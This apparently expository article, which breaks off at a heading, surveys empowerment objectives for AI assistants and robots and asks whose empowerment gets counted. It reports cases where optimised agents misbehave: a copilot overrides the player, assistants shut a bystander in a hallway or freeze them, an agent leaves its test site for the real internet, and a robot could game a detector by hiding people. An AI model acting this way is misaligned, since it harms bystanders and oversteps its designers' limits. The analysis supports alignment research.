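The other repair made the companion trust the player. The companion had kept out of the player's line of fire because its model treated a deadly shot from the player as being as likely as any other action. The designers removed from the model any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero.

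The enemies can move, shoot and idle as the player can, so one could compute their empowerment in the same way. The companion shoots them because its score contains no term for them. The designers decided whom the companion protects when they labelled one character as the player.

### What the designers say the robot must know

Salge and Polani recognise that a real robot has no such labels. They write that the robot needs a good enough model of the consequences of actions to compute a human's empowerment. It must also identify the human in its surroundings, the human's possible actions, how the human perceives the world through their sensors, and what the human can do with their actuators. Salge and Polani call this "not a trivial problem".

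They reply that the work has to be done only once. A designer must supply a reliable algorithm for detecting humans and plausible models of human perception and action, which can be highly simplified. The same principle then applies to a wide range of situations. The laser simulation supports this, since a designer could replace the laser with a locked gate without writing a new rule for the robot. If the person's sensors also included sight or hearing, the best place for the robot to stand would probably still be in the beam.

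A simplified model is good enough if its errors do not change which option scores highest. Suppose a robot can clear either a staircase leading to three rooms or a ramp leading to a garden. Under a standard model that assumes the person can walk, clearing the stairs lets them reach four places, counting where they are now, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. Clearing the ramp lets them reach two places, which gives 1 bit. If the person uses a wheelchair, clearing the stairs gives 0 bits and clearing the ramp still gives 1, so the standard model leads the robot to clear the wrong route.

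Errors about the sensors can matter as much. The Conversation describes the film *I, Robot*, in which robots confine people to protect them, and says that an empowerment principle would avoid this because confinement lowers human empowerment. Whether it does depends on which variables count. In the three-cell room, the locked plan scored higher once the phone and the lamps counted.

Salge and Polani point out that a robot's poor model also lowers empowerment, just as real noise does. They discuss the robot's own empowerment, but the same holds when it computes a person's. A robot with a good model of someone's kitchen and a poor model of their garden would give the kitchen a higher score, even if the person has equal control in both.

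They also stress the limitation of the horizon. A robot that looks a few steps ahead might stop a bullet or prevent a fall, but it would miss restrictions, such as environmental laws, that reduce people's options now and benefit them later. A short horizon is also inadequate for a patient under anaesthetic, who has zero empowerment for the next few seconds whatever the robot does. Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, the loss of any ability to recover unaided, even for a robot that is switched off but intact. To protect the patient, a robot has to look ahead to when they wake, and it needs a persistence condition that counts the person who wakes as the same agent.

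### How much of the independence from language survives

The proposal frees the robot from having to interpret "harm", "injure" or "obey". The robot can compare situations that no rule-writer thought of, without understanding language. But the First and Second Laws also contain the words "human being", and under the proposal the detector has to apply that concept. If engineers train the detector on labelled pictures, it learns the labellers' idea of what a human is. If it misses someone wrapped in blankets, the robot treats that person as part of R, and nothing later in the calculation corrects the mistake.

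Empowerment is so general that such a mistake is hard to notice. Guckelsberger and Salge say that one can define sensors and actuators for "any arbitrary separation" of an agent from the world. They argue that empowerment can help an agent maintain its own organisation, but acknowledge that their argument assumes a boundary "has been somehow established".

Later proposals have kept this division of labour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* changes the measure of power, but its world model still has a predefined list of humans and the actions open to each. The question of who counts as human already arises in a dungeon with one player and two enemies, though the paper describes it as something to expect in very large settings. The paper also suggests using what large language models have learned to list the goals people might have. That would make language a source of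 knowledge about people again, and it might supply the detector too.

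## Assistants trained to empower players and programmers

Salge and Polani wrote their models of people by hand. Since 2020, other researchers have trained assistants by reinforcement learning, with an estimate of a person's empowerment as part or all of the reward. Such an assistant still needs one variable for the person's action and another for the later state, and in each system someone chose both.

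### Counting the places another agent could reach

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

R = R₀ + c × (the human's empowerment)

where R₀ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions and c sets the weight of the second term. In their simplest test, a simulated human heads for a goal on a grid, and heavy blocks stand in the way. Only the assistant can move the blocks, and it doesn't know the goal. To estimate empowerment, they sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the human and the blocks. The simulator determined which cells the human could enter and reported where everything ended up.

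When blocks surrounded the human at the centre of the grid, this assistant enabled the human to reach the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal was faster, at 2.57 steps, when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. When it treated every cell as a possible goal, the human succeeded in only half the trials. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the human then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal.

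Counting final states doesn't work when positions vary continuously, and computing exact empowerment is too slow while a person is playing. Du and colleagues therefore used the variance of the final states of random trajectories. This proxy is rough, because variance depends on how far apart the states are as well as how many there are. Eleven equally likely landing spots a metre apart have a variance of 10 and give 3.46 bits of empowerment, while two spots 20 metres apart have a variance of 100 and give only 1 bit. Variance also includes scatter due to noise, so using it requires assuming that noise is small and the same everywhere.

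Twenty people tried the proxy in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program received the player's commands and could change them. Players landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose reward included the proxy. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control over the lander with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

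It is unclear whose empowerment went up, because the proxy measured the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random flights, and the player and the copilot steer the same lander. In a preliminary test with simulated pilots, the proxy raised the landing rate from 5.9% to 9.7% for a pilot that never fired a thruster and so had no influence to increase. With too much weight on the proxy, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which probably keeps many positions within the lander's reach, whoever is steering. The calculation is close to the one for the three-cell room with the boundary drawn around both person and robot, which gave a single number for the pair.

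Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) point out in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* that computing another agent's empowerment properly requires a list of its actions and a simulator to try them in. They wanted a helper that could learn by watching, so they replaced empowerment with "choice", which in its simplest form is the number of states that the other agent, the leader, can reach in n steps. A smoother form is the entropy H(Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ) of the leader's state n steps later. Neither formula uses the leader's actions, so the entropy includes noise. If a machine pushes an agent left or right at random, the agent has one bit of choice by the entropy measure but no empowerment.

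Leaving out the actions also made the two agents harder to separate. The state of the world includes the helper's position, so a helper could raise the entropy by moving around. Franzmeyer and colleagues call the two agents' states "intermingled". They removed the helper's contribution by computing the entropy with the helper's actions held fixed. They could do this because they knew which actions were the helper's.

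The larger experiments used a shortcut, the entropy of the leader's next action, read directly from the leader's program. This meant the method again depended on a list of the leader's actions. In one game, where two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper trained on the shortcut did about as well as a helper trained on the leader's own score. In a game of tag, helpers that shielded the leader from its pursuers did better than helpers trained on its score. But the entropy of the next action measures indecision as well as opportunity, since it is high both for a leader with several apples to choose from and for one that has no idea where to go.

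### Learning effective empowerment from experience

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids both the simulator and the search over possible behaviours. It trains the assistant on effective empowerment, the information that the person's actual way of behaving transmits. Write aᴴ for the human's action and s⁺ for a state at a random later time. The chance of looking one step further ahead falls by a constant factor γ each time, so with γ = 0.9 the average is about ten steps. The assistant maximises the expected value of

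I(aᴴ₀; s⁺ | s₀) + γ I(aᴴ₁; s⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(aᴴ₂; s⁺ | s₂) + …

Because the sum runs over the whole interaction, the assistant has a reason to act now so that the person has more influence later.

To estimate each term, the method trains three neural networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers. The network φ takes the current state, the robot's action aᴿ and the human's action. The network φ′ takes the same inputs without the human's action, and ψ takes a later state. Training is contrastive, which means that the networks learn to pick out the later state that really followed from among states that followed something else. After ideal training, multiplying the lists together gives, up to constants,

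φ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(s⁺)]

φ′ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ) / P(s⁺)]

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(s⁺) and leaves the logarithm of the factor by which the human's action changed the probability of that later state. This difference is the assistant's reward. Suppose soup is ready later 60% of the time after a cook picks up an onion, and 30% of the time averaged over everything the cook might have done. When the cook picks up an onion and soup follows, the reward is log₂(0.6/0.3), or 1 bit.

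The paper tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play stood in for the human.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

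The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. On a grid like Du and colleagues', it learned more slowly than their method with two blocks but did about as well, and it did much better with more blocks. In all of these experiments, the assistant had only one human to help, and that human was simulated. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes assistants of this kind that leave a bystander with fewer possible futures.

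The paper says its approach needs only one structural assumption, that there is "a notion of actions taken by the human agent". In Overcooked, the game supplies the human's action at every step. In a real kitchen, the assistant would have to decide which movements count as actions, and the paper lists observing them as an open problem. The later state covers the whole kitchen, including the robot, and the human has no separate sensor. The paper warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit this. For example, a robot could raise its score by pointing its camera at whatever the person is moving.

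Effective empowerment also depends on how much the person's actions vary, which in practice they do because people's goals vary. The paper links the measure to those goals by proving that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward, where β reflects how consistently the person picks better actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that possible rewards are spread evenly over the states, so the average depends on which states the designer listed, including any that nobody cares about.

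### A programmer represented by typed text

Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to a coding assistant. The state is the text of the program. At each step the assistant suggests a continuation, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and types more, or declares the program finished. The text editor records who typed what, so the assistant doesn't have to work out which actions are the programmer's.

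The method trains the assistant to write what the programmer would predictably have written and then stop. It starts from finished programs and cuts each one off at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each token (a short piece of text) that follows. The training example is the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, about 0.8 in the simulations. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and then 0.43, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

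The link to empowerment is an inequality. Write x for what the programmer types next, ℓ for the text so far and ℓ⁺ for the later text. Then

I(x; ℓ⁺ | ℓ) = H(x | ℓ) − H(x | ℓ⁺, ℓ) ≤ H(x | ℓ)

Predictable text has low entropy, so typing it gives the programmer little effective empowerment, and the assistant may as well type it instead. Ellis and colleagues call entropy a rough upper bound on effective empowerment. In their formal model, though, nothing the programmer types ever disappears, so the later text reveals what was typed, and empowerment equals entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the typed text is.

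Salge and colleagues warned about this case, in which a sensor records every past action. A programmer can type any token at any point, so the maximised form of empowerment is the same everywhere in a program. Only the programmer's habits distinguish routine code from a design decision, and the method estimates those habits with a language model. The model is given the text so far but not the problem the programmer is trying to solve, so it may assign a low probability to a line that is routine for the programmer.

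Representing the programmer by typed text also leaves out what the programmer understands. If one programmer understands a suggested function and another accepts it only because the tests pass, their files are identical and the method estimates the same empowerment for both, even though only the first can easily change the function later. The text doesn't have to come from a human either. The training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with an attempted solution by the language model Gemma-3-27B, which also served as the programmer in the main simulations.

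In those simulations, Gemma wrote programs for 554 competition problems with help from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. With the trained assistant, 17.6% of the programs passed every test, against 7.0% with the best alternative. When a different language model played the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. This second programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and 32% of those from the trained assistant, but only 15.6% of the programs written with the untrained assistant passed. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of help. The comparisons did not include the simulated programmer working alone.

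Eighteen people then tried two assistants on a short Python problem, without knowing which was which. One was the trained assistant, this time with a probability threshold of 1 in 16, which participants in a pilot had liked. The other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 preferred the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less, which is part of the method's purpose but is not the same as giving them more control over the program.

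### Language models as the agents being measured

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate the empowerment of language models themselves to measure general ability without writing a test for every task. They treat a model's text output as its action and the text it later receives as evidence of the later state. Their contrastive estimate is almost the same as the one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*.

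When sensor readings are text, someone has to decide when two of them are the same. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe one position, but a program that compares strings counts two. Song and colleagues convert each passage into numbers with a pretrained language model, which places similar meanings close together and so in effect determines how finely the sensor distinguishes readings. On a small grid with reworded descriptions, their error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

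They also had to decide what belongs to the agent. They count the prompt, the memory of earlier steps and any written reasoning as part of how the agent chooses its actions. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment on a grid from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

On simulated websites, models with higher empowerment estimates generally completed more tasks. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites, but the fourth showed no clear relationship, and the correlation across all four was only 0.39. Two of the failures came from what was counted as the later state. In 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, one model left the simulated site and browsed the real internet, where the variety of pages raised its score. In a customer-service test, small models invented many invalid commands and received a different error message for each, which the estimate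 counted as influence.

Song and colleagues also tried the estimate as a warning signal. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored slightly below zero (an artefact of the approximation). The estimate identified when the agent gained access, although nobody had labelled logging in as important. The experimenters knew which program was the agent and had a complete record of its inputs and outputs.

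### Scrambled keys

Even with a correct interface, the information measure can fail to reflect whether the controls are useful. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a keyboard whose keys have been randomly reassigned. Each key still produces exactly one character, so a keypress carries as much information about the next character on the screen as it did before, even though the person can now hardly type.

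Moving the boundary inward doesn't help. Suppose the person's action is the letter they intend, and habit sends their finger to that letter's old position. Each intended letter then reliably produces its own wrong letter, so the information is again the same.

Reddy and colleagues wanted to train interfaces for people who control a computer through unusual signals, such as gaze or hand movements. They assumed that people issue more erratic commands when an interface is confusing. Write x for the command, s for the current state and s′ for the next one. They added a term for how well the state predicts the command:

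I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

This does not solve the problem on a keyboard without errors. The character on the screen shows which key the person pressed, so H(x | s, s′) is zero and the score is just H(x), the overall variety of keypresses. With four keys, a fluent typist who uses all of them equally often and a confused one who presses them at random both score 2 bits. The extra term can help only when the command can't be inferred with certainty from the outcome.

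The score did help in practice. In records of people using existing interfaces, it tracked their success in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 across tasks. In a further study, 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose direction the program had rotated by an unknown angle. The program adjusted the angle to raise the score, and within half an hour people were reaching their targets more directly. The program tended to settle on either normal control or a 180-degree rotation, which reverses every movement. Reddy and colleagues say people find the reversed mouse easy to understand, but it is still a scrambled control, and raising the score did not rule it out.

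In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generalised the result, proving that no measure that ignores how goals are paired with outcomes can guarantee that people attain their goals. For example, if an interface delivers the intended one of two possible goals 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing useful, the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. If someone swaps the two outcomes, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

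Their remedy is the goal-based measure of power from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which gives every goal a score of zero under the swapped interface. To use this measure, the assistant needs a list of possible goals as well as the person's set of actions.

### Success with a ready-made interface

In all these systems the experimental set-up supplied the interface.

| Work | Action | Later state | Where they came from |
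|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | steps on a grid, or thruster commands | positions of human and blocks, or of the lander | simulator and game controls |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | the leader's moves | the leader's state, with the helper's actions held fixed | simulator |
| Reddy and colleagues | signals from keys, mouse, gaze or hand | next state of the cursor, robot or game | input device |
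| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | the cook's move | the whole kitchen | game |
| Ellis and colleagues | accepting, rejecting and typing | program text | text editor |
| Song and colleagues | the model's text output | text the model receives | test software |

The results show that an assistant can be useful without detecting agents or finding their boundaries, as long as someone has specified the interface. Many real products meet this condition. A powered wheelchair has a joystick and a text editor has a keyboard, so a designer can quickly list the actions a person can take with either.

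These studies show less about how much depends on that specification, because researchers rarely varied it. The main exception is the horizon, which had a large effect. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a helper in two scenes. In one it had to open a door for the leader, and in the other it only had to avoid blocking a dead-end corridor that contained the leader's goal. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper did both. With a short horizon it could block the corridor, because a dead end offers few choices. They also ran the method of Du and colleagues with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. That helper opened the door only at 3 steps and left the corridor free only at 1, so none of these horizons worked in both scenes.

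Reddy and colleagues found a similar reversal in records of Lunar Lander. One copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. When players did better, the information score was lower if measured one step ahead but higher if measured to the end of the game. They discovered this by comparing the score with the players' results, which an assistant that doesn't know the player's goal would not have. They conclude that the designer must know in advance how soon a person wants their commands to take effect.

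A ready-made interface also covers only the effects that pass through it. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending their method to assistants that recognise when a person would predictably take some action and take it for them. If such an assistant pays a routine bill, the text box does not contain the person's bank balance or the purchases it allows. Somebody has to add these to the later state before the assistant can account for how the payment changed the person's options.

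## Bystanders and populations: whose empowerment is counted

A powered wheelchair or a text editor has one user at a time, and a designer can list what that user can do. A hospital robot that assists a nurse also moves among patients, visitors and other staff, and a trolley it leaves in a doorway blocks all of them. Its designer has to decide whose empowerment should count, then specify an interface for each of those people.

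*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests what happens to a person whose empowerment the designer does not count. It cites Henry Evans, a quadriplegic user and researcher of assistive robots, who has said patients keep using such a device only if it also makes the caregiver's life much easier.

### A box in the hallway

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with three agents each. The assistant learns to raise the empowerment of one simulated human, the user. A second simulated human, the bystander, moves around the same grid but does not appear in the assistant's objective. Each human earns a reward for reaching a goal cell, and in some grids must touch a key first. The rewards are independent and both humans can stand on the goal cell at once, so they are not competing. Both take the shortest path to their goals, which are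 hidden from the assistant.

To estimate a human's empowerment, the program tries each of that human's possible first actions in many simulated futures. Everyone moves at random after the first step, and the program records the cell where the human ends up. It then computes how much information the first action carries about the final cell, treating all first actions as equally likely. The actuator is therefore the human's set of moves and the sensor is the human's position, and the program looks up both by the agent's label. Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on three older measures: the variance proxy of Du and colleagues and two versions of Franzmeyer and colleagues' "choice".

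Under this definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over time with that assistant than with one that acts at random. This is probably a lenient standard, because a random assistant also gets in people's way.

In the first example grid, boxes trap the user in a corner. The trained assistant pushes a box to the right, which gives the user more room and shuts the bystander in a hallway. It would have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards. Neither alternative changes the user's score, so the assistant has no incentive to choose either.

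Changing the assistant's abilities did not protect the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. An assistant without a body, which could move any box from a distance, also disempowered the bystander. When Yang and colleagues let this assistant freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so more often as training went on. This is probably because the two humans can't walk through each other, so a bystander who might step into the user's path makes the user's future position harder to control. The bystander lost empowerment in all four example grids, whichever of the four measures the assistant maximised.

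Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goals in the first grid to make 110 variations, keeping the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box.

The 96% rate applies to variations of a single grid, which they designed by hand with a narrow hallway and a trapped user. They say the effect requires some kind of bottleneck. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a later version of the paper reports rates of 27–56% for empowerment-maximising assistants in randomly generated grids. The generator still starts the user where boxes can block them in, so these rates describe worlds in which the user needs freeing.

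The later version also proves that the harm must occur under certain conditions. Suppose that some actions raise the user's empowerment and each lowers the bystander's by at least δ bits. If the assistant takes such actions η more times in total than the reference assistant does, the bystander loses at least ηδ bits through them. With δ = 0.5 and η = 2, that loss is at least 1 bit. If the assistant's other behaviour restores less than ηδ bits, the bystander ends up worse off. The theorem does not predict how often such actions are available in a real building.

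### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious fix is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Earlier research on social empowerment used this joint objective to help teams of agents coordinate. It worked better than Yang and colleagues expected; they had predicted it would be insufficient. In the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one learned to raise the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest.

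Across all 106 variations, the user's reward was significantly lower than with the original assistant, and the bystander's was significantly higher. Yang and colleagues show a full comparison for only one grid, where both people still did better than with a random assistant. They suggest that an assistant that accepts this trade-off might fit society's values better, but they leave open whose interests it should serve.

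The repair works only for bystanders the designer has already listed as agents, because the program needs a bystander's possible actions and position to compute the second term of the sum. Yang and colleagues warn that with several bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic.

Someone missing from the list can be worse off after the repair. Suppose an assistant can free the user only by pushing a box into one of two corridors. The left corridor gives a listed bystander 1 bit of empowerment, and the right one gives an unlisted visitor 2 bits. An assistant that counts only the user has no preference between them. An assistant that maximises joint empowerment always blocks the right corridor, because its sum includes the bystander's empowerment but not the visitor's.

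The sum can also increase when one listed person loses empowerment, as long as another gains more. If the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, an action that raises the user to 5 bits and leaves the bystander with none increases the total from 2 to 5.

### Counting goals instead of sensor readings

A second line of work changes both how each person's power is measured and how those measures are combined across people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure based on the goals a person could attain. In August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derived a revised version from axioms.

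A goal in this framework is a set of world states, such as all the states in which the garden gate is open. The goal-attainment capability C(s, g) is the discounted probability that a person in state s would attain goal g if they pursued it. If g already holds, C is 1. Otherwise it is

C(s, g) = γ × (expected value of C in the next state)

where γ is slightly below 1, and C is 0 if the world ends before the person attains the goal. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or 0.73.

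Individual power adds up the capabilities over all the goals the person might have:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives reliable control more weight than unreliable control. With the paper's recommended value of ζ = 2, someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, reaches whichever outcome they aim for half the time, so their power is log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

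The formula has no sensor variable, so it can count control over a neuron whose firing you never perceive. Such control adds to your power here if the list of goals includes the neuron's firing, even though it adds nothing to your empowerment.

However, the list of goals now largely determines which outcomes count as different, as the sensor did before. In the three-cell room, plan X locks the doors and connects three lamps, and plan Y opens the doors and connects one. If the goals are positions, the person can attain one under X and three under Y, so X scores 0 bits and Y scores 1.58 (ignoring the discount). If each combination of position and lamps is a separate goal, the person can attain eight under X and six under Y, so the robot chooses X and locks the doors again.

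*A Fair Objective* acknowledges that results can be distorted when some goals have many more variations than others. It suggests, as one alternative, treating every possible state as a goal. That avoids writing a separate list of goals, but in this room it also favours the locked doors if the robot's states record both position and lamps.

The robot still needs three things about people besides the goals: a list of the humans, the actions open to each, and a model of how each would behave when pursuing each goal. The behaviour model affects what the robot does. Suppose the robot decides how many options k to offer a person, each serving a different goal, and the person picks the intended one with probability

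e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Individual power is greatest at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, that is about 19 options for β = 3 and about 6 for β = 2. If the robot believes that β is 2 when it is really 3, it offers 6 options and leaves the person with 1.94 bits instead of 2.40. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible to both people.

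Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a grid world where a locked door separated a human from the goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The world model contained one human, who was already labelled.

### How the robot combines people

To combine several people, *A Fair Objective* uses

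P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h and the sum runs over everyone on the list. With ξ = 1, a person with no power adds 1 to the sum, a person with 2 bits adds ¼ and a person with 10 bits adds about a thousandth. A larger sum means a lower P, so the robot gains most by helping the people with the least power. The robot also aggregates P over future time steps and uncertain outcomes, in a way that makes it avoid periods and outcomes with low P.

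This rule prevents the one-sided trade that joint empowerment allows. When two people have 1 bit each, P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If the robot takes one person's only bit, that person's term in the sum rises from ½ to 1, so P falls below zero however much power the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham relate this protection to minimal individual rights.

The protection depends on how many people benefit. If everyone starts with 1 bit and the exponent is ξ, no gain to k others can compensate for reducing one person to 0 bits, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one person for ξ = 1, three for ξ = 2 and 1,023 for ξ = 10.

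### When the list of people is wrong

The formula can be applied to any list, correct or not. The table shows the results, with ξ = 1, when a robot that serves one person with 2 bits has the wrong list. The last column shows how much P rises if the robot gives the real person one more bit.

| Robot's list | P now | P after helping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| the person, counted twice | 1 | 2 | 1 |
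| the person and a mannequin with 0 bits | −0.32 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| the person and ten such mannequins | −3.36 | −3.34 | 0.02 |

The smaller gain matters because the robot does not always choose the best action. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the action's score and βᵣ sets how strictly the robot maximises. *A Fair Objective* recommends this caution because the measure will probably miss some aspects of power. Suppose the robot can either help the person or do nothing, Q equals the resulting P, and βᵣ is 5, the value in the 2025 experiment. With the correct list, the robot helps 97% of the time. This falls to 63% with one mannequin on the list and to 52%, close to chance, with ten.

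A mannequin gets so much weight because the formula gives more weight to those with less power, in order to protect them. A patient under anaesthetic may also have close to 0 bits if γ is low enough that goals attained after waking hardly count. Only the patient should have that weight, but both enter the formula as the same number. The information needed to distinguish them has to come from whatever produced the list of agents to count.

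The figure of 0 bits assumes that the same outcome occurs whatever the mannequin "does". If instead chance produces one of four outcomes with equal probability, and each is a possible goal, then with ζ = 2 the mannequin has log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits, and P falls to −2.09. The robot could then raise P by 1.77 by making the mannequin's surroundings predictable, whereas giving the real person another bit would raise it by 0.04.

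Counting someone twice can remove another person's protection, even though helping the double-counted person still gains 1 bit in the table. Suppose a user and a bystander have 1 bit each, and the robot lists the user twice because two cameras each reported a person. The sum is now 1.5. If the robot takes the bystander's last bit and raises the user to 3 bits, the sum falls to ⅛ + ⅛ + 1 = 1.25, so P rises and the robot prefers a trade it would have refused with the correct list.

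Leaving a person out affects P in the same way as listing them with unlimited power, because either way they add nothing to the sum. One of the axioms requires that adding a person with unlimited power not change P. Suppose one person has 2 bits of power and another has none. If both are on the list, giving a bit to the second raises P by 0.74, and giving it to the first raises P by 0.15. If the second is missing from the list, giving them a bit doesn't change P, while giving it to the first raises P by 1, so the robot helps the person who already has more.

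The framework avoids another problem by keeping its list of humans fixed. If a detector instead updated the list at every step, P for the same two people would rise from −0.32 to 2 when the detector failed to detect the powerless one. No amount of help to that person could raise P above 2, so a robot able to influence the detector would have a reason to hide them. Removing people from the list when they die would create a worse incentive. The designer therefore needs a persistence condition that keeps people on the list even if they go undetected or die.

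Births raise a similar difficulty. Adding a second person with 2 bits lowers P from 2 to 1, just as counting the first person twice does. Therefore, if the list could grow, a robot maximising P would have a reason to prefer a smaller population. Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that problems of population ethics and of identifying "who counts as human" might arise in very large settings, and the 2026 paper calls them likely.

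The list also leaves out what people can do only together, because P depends only on the power of individuals. The 2026 paper mentions computing the power of groups from their collective goals instead, but the designer would then have to decide which groups to include.

### What a guarantee about the modelled person covers

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. It is the information, in bits, that an observer who watches what happens would gain about which goal the person was pursuing. Write G for the goal, ξ for the sequence of states that follows (this ξ is unrelated to the exponent in P) and A for the person's actions. They proved that

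B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

The second term is goal revelation, the third is the information that the person's actual behaviour transmits, and the last is empowerment, in the form that lets each action respond to earlier events. B is a minimum computed from individual power, and it rests on the argument that if people usually attain the goal they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome. B therefore requires that no sequence of states satisfies two goals at once.

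The earlier interface delivers the intended one of two goals 90% of the time, and B guarantees 0.53 of its 0.9 bits of goal revelation. If someone swaps the two outcomes, B falls to zero.

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can pursue their goals. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can let a person either flip one of seven switches at each step or move towards one of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give 9 bits of empowerment and the goals give 3.70, although the switches serve none of the goals. Empowerment and goal revelation also diverge in environments that weren't built to separate them. In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8%.

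To compute B, the robot needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore describes the modelled human, and applies to the actual one only as far as the model is accurate. If the model predicts that a person who wants a lift to go up or down will succeed 90% of the time, the robot computes the same guarantee of 0.53 bits. But if the person can't reach the buttons, the lift doesn't respond to their goal and the true goal revelation is zero. The robot would also compute 0.53 bits for a mannequin if it applied this model to one. The theorem covers a single human, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave its extension to several people for later work.

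They also offer a check that does not use the behaviour model. From records of a deployed system, one can estimate how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how often a randomly chosen goal would have come true anyway. Write p for the first rate and q for the second. Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With four equally likely goals and a 90% success rate, the measure gives 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using it only for monitoring, because rewarding a system based on the measure would corrupt it. To apply the measure, someone has to label which goal the person was pursuing in each stretch of the record. A bystander who never uses the system has no such record, so the measure cannot detect what that person has lost.

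## A glider in the Game of Life: an agent with no labelled parts

A program that keeps a list of agents can look up what each one can do and where it is. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life has no such list. It is a simulated world made of a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and one rule updates them all at the same time. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

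Some patterns persist under this rule. A block is a 2×2 square of on-cells that never changes. A blinker is a row of three on-cells that switches between horizontal and vertical. A glider has five on-cells, and every four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The program contains only cells, even though the glider looks like an object crossing the grid. To compute a glider's empowerment, somebody has to decide which cells are the glider, which changes to them count as actions, what the glider senses, and when a later glider is still the same one.

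### Five cells or 22

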